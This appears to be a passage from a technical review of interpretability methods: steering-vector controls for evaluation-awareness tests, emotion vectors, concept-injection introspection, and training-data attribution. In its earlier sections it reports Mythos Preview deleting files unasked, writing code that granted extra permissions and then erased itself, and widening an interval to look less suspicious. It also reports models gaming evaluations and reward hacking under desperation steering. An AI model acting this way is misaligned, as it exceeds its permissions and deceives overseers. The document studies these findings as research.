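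cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in size or even direction. The objection is a strong one. A score of 6 asserts that awareness shaped a choice, but the judge infers this from readouts, and a direction can track a test without driving the conduct in question. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports a direction that distinguishes evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of about 0.81 but doesn't identify deliberate underperformance.

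### Control vectors that aren't neutral

The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, a model with public weights. The team used a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone, steered at every layer, and used two capability tests to check that steering hadn't broken the model. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an article by Smith marked as AI-generated, reports the result but gives no exact rates.

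One control vector came from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the bottom or the top shelf. It changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector contrasting evaluation with deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, with the model often saying that it was being evaluated. Stronger steering also didn't always have a larger effect. Some vectors made the model mention evaluation less often and made it less likely to misbehave when it didn't mention evaluation, which is the opposite of what evaluation gaming predicts.

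This result doesn't overturn Anthropic's, which came from a different model. In the Opus 4.6 audits, the control vectors also had much smaller effects than the testing-versus-conversation vector. According to Smith, the UK team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming. But the shelf vector shows that an irrelevant contrast isn't a neutral baseline, so subtracting its effect doesn't isolate the effect of evaluation awareness.

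Unrelated vectors are better used to estimate how large an effect can arise by chance, which takes many of them. If one target vector and m controls were interchangeable, the target would have the largest effect with probability 1/(m + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 controls. Trying several targets makes it more likely that one of them ranks first by chance. With four targets and three controls, this would happen four times in seven. These calculations use only the ranking, and a target with a much larger effect than every control is stronger evidence than its rank suggests. The shelf result also implies that researchers should test controls in both directions, since the sign of an irrelevant contrast is arbitrary.

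Random vectors are a weaker control than vectors built from unrelated sentences. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any direction chosen in advance, so it hardly moves activations along the directions that matter for a behaviour. A vector built from real sentences probably overlaps more with them. A replication in the discussion of *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* is consistent with this. Steering towards automated grading raised a model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33 and lowered its agreeableness from 77 to 62, while a Gaussian random vector moved them only to 24 and 78. This shows that not every vector of that size has the same effect, but a vector from unrelated sentences still might.

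Even a random direction can change a model's outputs. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the open model OLMo, a random direction lowered the rate of outputs in a category called SOCIAL by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The directions under study had much larger effects. At the higher strength, the rate was 33.9 points above the random control with positive steering and 24.9 points below it with negative steering. However, a single random direction is weak evidence of how large the effects of other random directions would be.

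A related problem is that a steering vector can change behaviours other than the intended one. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures how steering against bias, harmful output or false statements affects secondary behaviours such as sycophancy.

### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

Anthropic also used steering to study why an earlier version of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. The researchers took real coding sessions, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times while steering it with different vectors. They built emotion vectors from stories about characters who feel a given emotion, and persona vectors from a model prompted to adopt different personalities.

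Anthropic was surprised to find that vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Anthropic suggests that positive emotion pushes the model to act at once, while negative emotion pushes it to stop and think.

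The researchers then looked at sessions without steering. The positive emotion vectors were more active, and the negative and rigour-related ones less active, before destructive actions than at otherwise similar moments where the model paused to think. This shows, as steering alone can't, that these directions vary on ordinary inputs in the way the explanation requires. It is still a correlation, and something else about those moments could cause both the activations and the action.

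The steering effect in this experiment was the rate of destructive actions under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. The subtraction cancels any damage that steering does regardless of sign, which partly makes up for the lack of a reported control with an unrelated vector. But it can also hide a real effect, because the difference could be close to zero if adding and subtracting a vector both reduce a behaviour, as happened with the "unsafe and risky code" feature.

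### Emotion or situation?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotion vectors may be proxies for situations. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction built from stories about desperate characters may partly encode having few options left. If the model's behaviour depends on the situation, steering with the emotion vector works only because that vector overlaps with the model's representation of the situation.

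Suppose a behaviour depends on the activation's component along w, a direction that represents "a clear path is open", and the vector for "relaxed" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with w. Adding 5 units of "relaxed" then adds 3 units along w, which changes the behaviour even if no later layer responds to relaxation itself.

The strongest evidence for this view is that "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect. Both could put the model in a context that calls for care. Peiris also points to earlier experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering towards desperation increased reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) without making the text sound desperate. This is weaker evidence, because a state could influence a decision without affecting the tone.

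The proposed test uses episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. In one, it wrote code that gave the model extra permissions and then erased itself. In another, it accidentally saw the right answer to a task and widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious. Anthropic reported autoencoder features for concealment and manipulation in these episodes, but no emotion readings. Peiris argues that if the emotion readings are flat while the concealment features are active, the emotion directions do not capture what matters for safety. A second test would check whether features for reward hacking become active before or after the desperation vector rises.

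The first test would show whether monitoring emotions is enough to catch concealment, but it seems less able to decide between the two hypotheses. Flat readings wouldn't show that the vectors were stand-ins in the destructive-action experiment, since the two behaviours may have different causes. Active readings would fit both hypotheses, because situations and emotions are correlated. A more direct test would be to build a vector for the situation, remove its component from the emotion vector, and steer with the remainder. If the effect disappeared, the emotion vector was probably a stand-in for the situation. Peiris accepts that identifying the right set of directions would require further interventions.

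### When the model reports the injection

Steering is harder to interpret if the model can detect it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used concept injection to test whether models can. Lindsey told the model that researchers may insert a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials, he added a vector for a concept, such as the difference between activations on all-caps and ordinary text.

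Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and identified it, for example as something related to loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its reply, before it could have inferred the concept from its own writing. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, none of the released models gave a false report in 100 trials, which puts the true rate of false reports below about 3% with 95% confidence.

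The paper sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the internal state, and the state's influence on the report must not pass through the model's own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, and a tendency to say the word isn't enough. The paper doesn't directly show that the model meets this last condition. An injection could make the model more likely both to say "yes" and to name the concept without the model representing anything about itself.

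Later work has weakened the introspective interpretation. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested rival explanations. The results were "fairly messy", and other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection. Because similar effects occur in open models, Shiller argues that developers have to show that their own models are different.

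For steering as evidence, whether this counts as introspection matters less than the fact that an injected vector can itself affect the model's response. In another of Lindsey's experiments, researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, and the model then described it as an accident. When they had also injected a vector for "bread" into the earlier activations, the model described the word as intentional. A steered model's account of its own behaviour may therefore result from the steering.

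A model's self-reports and its behavior can also respond to different steering vectors. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models on questionnaires about risk and on risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their behavior, so a change in one is weak evidence of a change in the other.

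Detection could be a particular problem for tests that suppress evaluation awareness, because a model that notices tampering has a new reason to suspect it is being tested. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering may become less useful as models grow more aware, and that steering against a fact the model clearly knows may do more harm than steering against an uncertain inference, such as whether it is being evaluated. Lindsey told the models in the prompts to expect an injection, so the 20% detection rate doesn't show how often a model would notice steering during an ordinary audit.

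## What a training counterfactual asks, and measuring it by retraining

Retraining on altered data D′ can show how a behaviour got into the network, which steering and the other activation interventions can't. But the question "what if this example had been absent?" doesn't fully specify an experiment, and different ways of completing it can give opposite answers.

### Completing the question

The same one-weight model, y = wx, now starts at w = 0 and trains on one example at a time, with x = 1 throughout. Each update moves w halfway to the target. Example A has target 2 and example B has target 4. The table gives the final output at x = 1.

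| Change to the training run | A first, then B | B first, then A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 | 2 |
| Skip A's update | 2 | 2 |
| Halve A's weight in the loss | 2.25 | 2 |
| Replace A with a second copy of B | 3 | 3 |

In the run with A first, A raises the output by 0.5 compared with skipping it, but lowers it by 0.5 compared with using a second copy of B instead. In the run with B first, skipping A makes no difference, because w has already reached A's target. The average effect of skipping A over the two orders is 0.25, which is not its effect in either run. The effect also depends on when w is measured: with A first, skipping A changes w by 1 immediately after A's update, but by only 0.5 after B's update.

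*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes changes to the training set by giving every available example a number that multiplies its loss. Zero removes the example, one keeps it, and other values reweight it. To replace an example, the researcher sets its number to zero and raises another's from zero to one.

Removing text also leaves less data to train on. Mohri (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that language models trained with a lot of compute on scarce data benefit even from documents with shuffled words. So if a model gets worse after a researcher removes some text, the cause may partly be the amount of text removed rather than its content. Replacing the text avoids this problem, but then the result also depends on the replacement.

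The researcher must also decide how many examples to remove together. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the network learns it if at least one of them is in the training data. Removing only one document doesn't affect whether the network learns the fact, but removing both prevents it. This is the same OR gate that appears in activation patching, with documents in place of components.

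### One run or the training procedure

Biderman and colleagues distinguish two versions of the question that papers often conflate. The first is how models trained with and without the example would differ on average if we reshuffled the data and retrained. The second is how the example affected the particular model produced by the actual run. The answers can differ because data encountered later in training has more influence, so an example that happened to come near the end may matter a lot to this model but little on average.

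Ilyas and Engstrom express the difference as an error formula. Let f be the output after training on D′, and f̂ a method's prediction of it. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the seed. In the toy model, the unaltered data give 2.5 or 2 depending on their order, so the best single prediction is 2.25, with a squared error of 0.0625. Fixing the seed removes this variance.

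Someone who wants to know why a released model repeats a falsehood about them is asking about the training run that produced that model, while a developer deciding whether to buy a dataset for the next model needs the average effect over possible runs. Reusing the seed isn't quite enough to hold a run fixed, because deleting an example can shift every later example into a different batch. It is safer to set the example's loss to zero or to replace the example in place.

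### One altered row in 32 training runs

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, carried out the exact experiment at a small scale. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds and four versions of the data. The versions differ in one row of the 256-row batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate (the size of the updates) reaches its peak. One version, the twin, keeps the original row. The other three replace it with a fixed row of 1,024 tokens that contains one of these 194-token passages:

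- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964, and whose full name occurs four times in the training data
- an invented account of Gizmo Harrington, supposedly the Beatles' session pianist, whose name never occurs
- random keyboard characters.

For each seed, the weights of all four runs were bitwise identical at step 199. Training was deterministic, so every later difference between the runs comes from that row.

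The new row differs from the twin's along its whole length, so Speck and Shepard isolated the passage's effect by comparing the two prose versions. One model was trained on the Nicol passage and the other on the Harrington passage, and they checked whether each model predicted its own passage better than the other model did. The table gives the average advantage in cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the correct tokens, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). An advantage of 0.04 nats means about 4% more probability on a typical token. The intervals in the last row follow from the reported figures.

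| | Harrington passage | Nicol passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fifty steps after exposure | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Final step | 0.010 (p = 0.25) | −0.009 (p = 0.71) |
| Minimum detectable effect, final step | 0.025 | 0.079 |
| 95% interval, final step | −0.009 to 0.028 | −0.067 to 0.048 |

After fifty steps, the advantage was present with all eight seeds for both passages, so one exposure was enough for measurable learning. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected no advantage for either passage. The minimum detectable effect is the true average effect that eight seeds would detect 80% of the time.

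There is good evidence that the effect faded for the Harrington passage, because the final interval excludes the original 0.039, but up to about 70% of the original effect could remain. The evidence for the Nicol passage is weak. The final interval includes the original 0.044, and the test would have detected a persisting effect of that size only about one time in three.

These tests also concern the average over seeds. The difference between two runs with the same seed is an exact fact about those runs, and it can be nonzero even when the average difference is zero.

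Despite the null result, the altered row had a lasting effect on the weights. At the end of training, the average distance between an altered run's weights and its twin's was 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. This distance grew from about 1.4 after fifty steps to 235 at the end, while the advantage on the passage shrank. Random characters moved the weights about as far as prose did, so the distance doesn't reflect what the passage taught.

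The runs also did not become very different as functions. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between two sets of weights, relative to the losses at the line's ends. It averaged 0.15 between an altered run and its twin and 4.93 between runs with different seeds. Speck and Shepard preregistered only one test, which compared the barriers for the two prose passages. The difference was 0.007, well below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032. The measurements on the passages themselves were exploratory.

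Comparing each altered run with its twin would have been misleading. At the final step, the largest such difference was 0.052 nats, on a passage that the altered model had *not* been trained on. Changing any row slightly changes the course of training, and the resulting drift can exceed the effect of the row's content. Measuring the effect of an example's content therefore requires a control edit, even with an exact training counterfactual, much as steering requires control vectors.

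Speck and Shepard tested one model size and one early step, with a single exposure. They suggest that larger, repeated or earlier interventions would be easier to detect. Studying three passages took about 315 hours of training, at 9.8 hours per run.

### Averaging over many runs

Training on random subsets makes it possible to study many examples at once. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as

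mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S],

where S is a random subset of the data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the model's accuracy at predicting the tokens of x. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses the same definition.

For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on random quarters of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so the same 400 models provided a score for every document. Unusual text scored highest. For example, a press release in capital letters scored 0.65, while a report of a specific news event scored 0.28 and an article from a stock-options template scored only 0.04. A low score can mean that models learn the same text from other documents, or that the text is too irregular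 for models to learn even when they train on it.

The size of the subsets also affects the score. Suppose again that either of two documents is enough to teach a fact, and score the model 1 if it knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't. One document then makes a difference only when the other is missing from the subset.

| Comparison | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Remove one document from the full data | 0 |
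| Include one or not, in random 75% subsets | 0.25 |
| Include one or not, in random 50% subsets | 0.5 |
| Include one or not, in random 25% subsets | 0.75 |
| Remove both documents from the full data | 1 |

With ten other copies and 25% subsets, the effect would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. Zhang and colleagues also trained each model for 60 passes over its subset, whereas large language models often make a single pass. Their scores show which kinds of text models tend to memorise, but they don't measure the effect of one exposure in one large run.

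Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, use subset runs to predict the result of training on a new subset. For one fixed test input, a datamodel is the formula

predicted output = θ₀ + Σⱼ θⱼ · 1[example j is in S],

where the output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest wrong logit. To fit the coefficients, they trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes. At their rate of 40,000 models a day on one machine with eight processors, this takes about a week. The fit penalises non-zero coefficients, because most training images should have no effect on a given test image.

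On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of retrained models. The datamodels also predicted the effects of targeted removals. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images (0.4% of the data) made models misclassify the test image. Changing the labels of 35 chosen training images had the same effect.

A sum of separate effects works surprisingly well, given how training examples can interact. In the example with two documents, the best linear fit to random halves is 0.25, plus 0.5 for each document present. It predicts 0.25 with neither, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, while the true values are 0, 1 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues stress that datamodels describe a class of models, not a specific one. A high correlation with the average output therefore doesn't mean that a datamodel predicts what a particular run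 would have done.

Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible to train language models hundreds of thousands of times. Small models could perhaps stand in for large ones, since *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) concludes that training data influences small and large models similarly.

### Averaging over examples in one run

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimate memorisation in one realised run without retraining. They borrow difference-in-differences, a method from economics, and average over examples instead of over runs. For a batch that the model trains on at step g, the estimate at a later checkpoint c is

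(change in performance on the batch from g − 1 to c) − (change on held-out text from g − 1 to c).

Suppose the average log-likelihood of the batch rises from −5,000 to −4,900, while the average for held-out text rises from −5,010 to −4,930. The model improves by 100 on the batch and by 80 on text it never trained on, so the estimate is 20. Comparing only the final values would give 30, because the batch was already 10 easier to predict at the start.

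The method assumes that without training on the batch, performance on it would have changed as much as performance on held-out text. This is reasonable if text is assigned to batches at random. It also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, which is clearly true during a single pass through the data.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Checkpoints were available every 1,000 steps, so they treated each 1,000 batches as one group. They sampled 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. Larger models memorised more and retained it longer, and the smallest retained nothing detectable. The models learned something from every group when they trained on it, but by the end of the first pass many groups no longer had a significant effect, and the most recent groups had the strongest effects. This agrees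 with the fading in Speck and Shepard's runs. An earlier study of Pythia had found that position in training made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that study's different metrics and statistics.

The result is an average over sequences, so it can't show whether the model memorised a particular one. Lesci and colleagues also measured only how training on a sequence affects the model's prediction of that same sequence. That effect could disappear even if training on the sequence had a lasting effect on the model's behaviour on other text.

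### Removing a whole topic

At larger scales, researchers usually change large groups of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list, and this took out 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. They repeated some of the remaining text to match the total number of training tokens, so the counterfactual was training on less of the filtered text and repeating more of the rest.

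The removed group also included documents outside the topic. When O'Brien and colleagues applied a trained classifier to the documents flagged in the final phase, it approved nearly half of them. The experiment shows the combined contribution of the flagged documents but doesn't attribute the knowledge to any one of them.

The choice of test also mattered. On the standard multiple-choice questions about such biology, always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing the options together. On this last test, the filtered models scored at about chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it, since the models could still answer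 questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

They also compared filtering with methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model. Those methods soon stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on unrelated Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on relevant biology papers much better. Two models can therefore give equally poor answers even when only one of them learned the material.

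Training data can be removed in units smaller than a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens worked better than filtering documents at every scale tested, and that both became more effective with more training compute. Models trained on the filtered data scored near chance on medical questions and did slightly worse in the neighbouring subject of biology.

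Filtering seems to work less well on a model's tendencies than on its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They speculate that models learn precise facts from a small share of documents, but can develop a tendency such as toxicity without them. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), filtering out discussion of AI added only marginal gains once the training data contained extra documents about well-behaved AI. This only weakly supports their speculation, because the added documents may have had the same effect as filtering and left little room for further improvement.

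### The goblin investigation

Developers sometimes need to explain a behaviour without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI used several comparisons that took less compute than retraining, and they support different claims.

Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. This dates the change only roughly, and OpenAI says it may have started earlier. A new model differs from the old one in many ways, so we can't tell from the rise what caused it.

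After GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with that personality as without it. But its prompt asked for playful language, and the users who chose it may have asked different questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the prompt, the users or the training.

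OpenAI then compared answers that models produced during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them. This is the strongest evidence about the mechanism, because reinforcement learning strengthens answers that score well. It doesn't show that the words themselves raised the score, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Scoring the same answer with only the creature changed would test that.

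OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if another part of training encouraged mentions of goblins with or without the prompt.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with these words. OpenAI suggests a loop in which one stage of training rewards the habit and later stages train on the model's own outputs. The search shows that the data had the examples such a loop would need, but not how much they contributed to the habit.

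Mentions of these creatures fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March. Retiring a personality removes a prompt and doesn't require changing the weights, so the fall is not evidence about training. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so it wasn't a test of the remedy either.

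The comparisons make a good case that the Nerdy reward encouraged the habit. They don't show how much of the habit would have appeared anyway, or how much of its spread came from reused outputs. OpenAI has since both removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, so fewer goblins in a later model wouldn't show which change mattered. To find out, OpenAI could start three runs from one checkpoint saved before the personality training: one with the reward, one without it, and one with the reward but with creature words filtered from the reused outputs.

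## Estimating the effect of training data without retraining

Each retraining run measures the effect of one change to the training data, but a developer may want to know how each of millions of documents affected a model. Most methods of training data attribution therefore estimate these effects without retraining for each document. Many start from the influence function, a formula from robust statistics that predicts what happens when one example's weight in the loss changes slightly. It uses a gradient in place of retraining, much as attribution patching uses one in place of activation patching.

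### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples. We then give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ; θ) + ε L(z; θ).

At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ; θ) + ε ∇L(z; θ) = 0.

For small ε, the first term has changed by about HΔθ, where Δθ is the movement of the minimum and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The second term is about ε∇L(z; θ̂). The two must cancel, so

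Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂).

The inverse Hessian makes the parameters move far in directions where the loss is flat and little where it curves steeply. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain. To predict the change in some output f, we multiply by its gradient:

Δf ≈ −ε ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂).

The two-point example from the start shows how accurate this estimate is. Fitting y = wx to (1, 2) and (1, 4) gives w = 3. With the loss ½(wx − y)², H is 1 and the gradient for the second point is 3 − 4 = −1. Setting ε = −½ gives a predicted change of −0.5, which would lower w to 2.5, but refitting without that point gives w = 2.

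The prediction is too small because H still includes the curvature that the removed point contributed. With n points at x = 1, the formula predicts a change of (w − y)/n, while refitting changes w by (w − y)/(n − 1). The formula therefore predicts half of the true change for two points, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

A large dataset doesn't make the formula accurate if one point dominates. When the points have different values of x, the formula captures a fraction 1 − x²/Σxᵢ² of the true change for a point at x. A point at x = 10 among 99 points at x = 1 supplies about half of the total curvature, so the formula misses about half of that point's effect.

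### What goes wrong in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that H has an inverse. Deep networks generally violate all three assumptions.

The formula can predict the wrong sign when training is unfinished, as in the one-weight run from the previous section. There, w starts at 0 and moves halfway to target 2 (example A) and then halfway to target 4 (example B), ending at 2.5. If we apply the formula at that point, it predicts that removing A would change w by ½ × (2.5 − 2) = 0.25, raising it to 2.75. Skipping A actually lowers the final w to 2. At the optimum, A holds w below B's target, but in this short run A mainly helped to move w up from 0.

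For the network y = (u + v)x, H has no inverse. The loss depends only on u + v, so every entry of H is 1 for data at x = 1. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry. The damped formula then changes u and v equally and leaves u − v unchanged, as gradient descent does. A larger λ shrinks the estimate.

In deep networks, H can also have negative eigenvalues, so the loss curves downwards in some directions. Zhu and Cangelosi describe replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is derived by treating the network's outputs as linear in its weights near their current values. G never has negative eigenvalues, and the estimate becomes −ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z), where I is the identity matrix.

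In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues worked out what question this modified formula answers, and named the answer the proximal Bregman response function. Start from the trained network, with weights θₛ, and find the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ D(outputs on xᵢ with θ, outputs on xᵢ with θₛ) + ε L(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

D is a Bregman divergence, which for squared error is half the squared difference between the two outputs. For small ε, the solution moves by −ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z), which matches the modified formula. With a negative ε, we push the trained network to do slightly worse on z while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to where they were. Asking how the network responds to this push makes sense even without a unique optimum or finished training, but it differs from asking what would have happened if z had never been in the data.

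### EK-FAC

For a large network, even G is far too big to store. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of G has about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids storing all of these entries by treating each layer separately and breaking its part of G into two small matrices.

For one input, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's input a, and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If we assume that these vary independently, the average of aaᵀ (call it A) and the average of ggᵀ (call it S) are enough to approximate the layer's part of G. Applying the inverse to a matrix of gradients V then takes only

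S⁻¹ V A⁻¹,

with two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 instead of one with 17 million rows. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions that A and S define but measures how much the gradients actually vary along each one.

In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to make influence functions practical for language models with up to 52 billion weights. The estimates still approximate how the trained network would respond to a change in its training data, not what retraining would produce.

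### Comparing estimates with retraining

The most direct check is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model again without one example and compares the actual change with the predicted one. This requires a training run for every example, and the effect of one example is usually small. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that noise from the initial weights and the composition of batches often hides this effect. Some training examples did have a consistent effect on particular test examples, but such pairs were rare.

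Researchers therefore usually remove many examples at once and compute the linear datamodeling score, or LDS.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the output of interest, such as the loss on one test example.
3. Predict each model's output by adding up the estimated effects of the examples left out.
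4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over test examples.

A score of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means that its predictions don't help to rank them. The LDS doesn't measure whether the predictions have the right scale. For example, in least squares with every point at x = 1, the influence function underestimates the effect of every removal of a given size by the same factor, so its LDS would still be 1.

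Ilyas and Engstrom ran this test on two existing methods, EK-FAC and TRAK. TRAK compares compressed gradients and can average over several models. On small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the methods reached about 0.25 when 1% of the data was missing. On a language model with two billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions, they did no better than guessing. The comparison puts TRAK at a particular disadvantage because the true values came from runs with one fixed seed, and an average over models can't predict effects specific to that seed.

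### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation needs no assumption about an optimum because it follows the updates themselves. Let rₜ be the rate at which the weights at step t change as we reduce z's weight in the loss. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give a rule for it, here with symbols adapted:

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + (η/b) ∇L(z; θₜ),

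where η is the step size, b is the batch size, Hₜ is the Hessian for the current batch, and the last term appears only if z is in that batch. The first term carries the earlier effect through the new update.

In the one-weight run, η is 0.5 and both b and H are 1. A's gradient at w = 0 is −2, so r is −1 after A's update. B's update halves it to −0.5. The predicted output without A is therefore 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, which is correct. The same calculation gives −1.5 for B, which is also correct. But if we remove both examples, adding the two effects gives a predicted output of 0.5, while a run that skips both stays at 0. The prediction is wrong because the effects of the two examples interact, even though the derivative is exact.

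Computing the rule forwards tracks the effect of one training example at a time. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the same derivative backwards. It starts from the gradient of one output with respect to the final weights and goes back through the training run step by step, recording how much each example in each batch contributed. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on that output. The underlying algorithm saves a small number of states and recomputes the rest, to avoid storing the weights from every step.

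In practice, each pass of MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image this took 15 minutes on a single processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of test images, while theirs stays roughly constant. MAGIC is also a poor choice for testing the removal of one particular set of training examples, since retraining without them takes only one run. It is more useful for predicting how each of many different removals would affect the same output.

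The predictions are very accurate for small removals. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on the two-billion-weight language model, and its predicted losses were about the right size. Accuracy falls as more data is removed, as the example with A and B suggests. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed, but on a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories, the score was above 0.99 in both cases.

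These language-model results all concern fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the method would work for a full pretraining run. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change to the examples' weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this by treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the method then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

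Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for many outputs by starting a backward pass from a weighted sum of their gradients. With 100 passes for 500 outputs, their method SPELL reached an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories, so reducing the computation this way loses a lot of accuracy. A related method, MAGE, recovered the full table of influences on CIFAR-10 with a relative error of 0.16, yet its LDS was 0.34. The relative error gives most weight to the outputs with the largest influences, whereas the LDS counts every output equally.

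### Predicting a distribution of models

MAGIC predicts how one run would have changed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead ask how removing an example would change the distribution of models that different seeds produce. They consider changes in the distribution's mean and variance, and the Wasserstein distance between the distributions with and without the example.

These can differ even in the one-weight model. If the order of A and B is random, removing A lowers the mean output by 0.25 and eliminates the variance, because the output without A is always 2. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A method that estimates only average effects would have ranked that point as less important.

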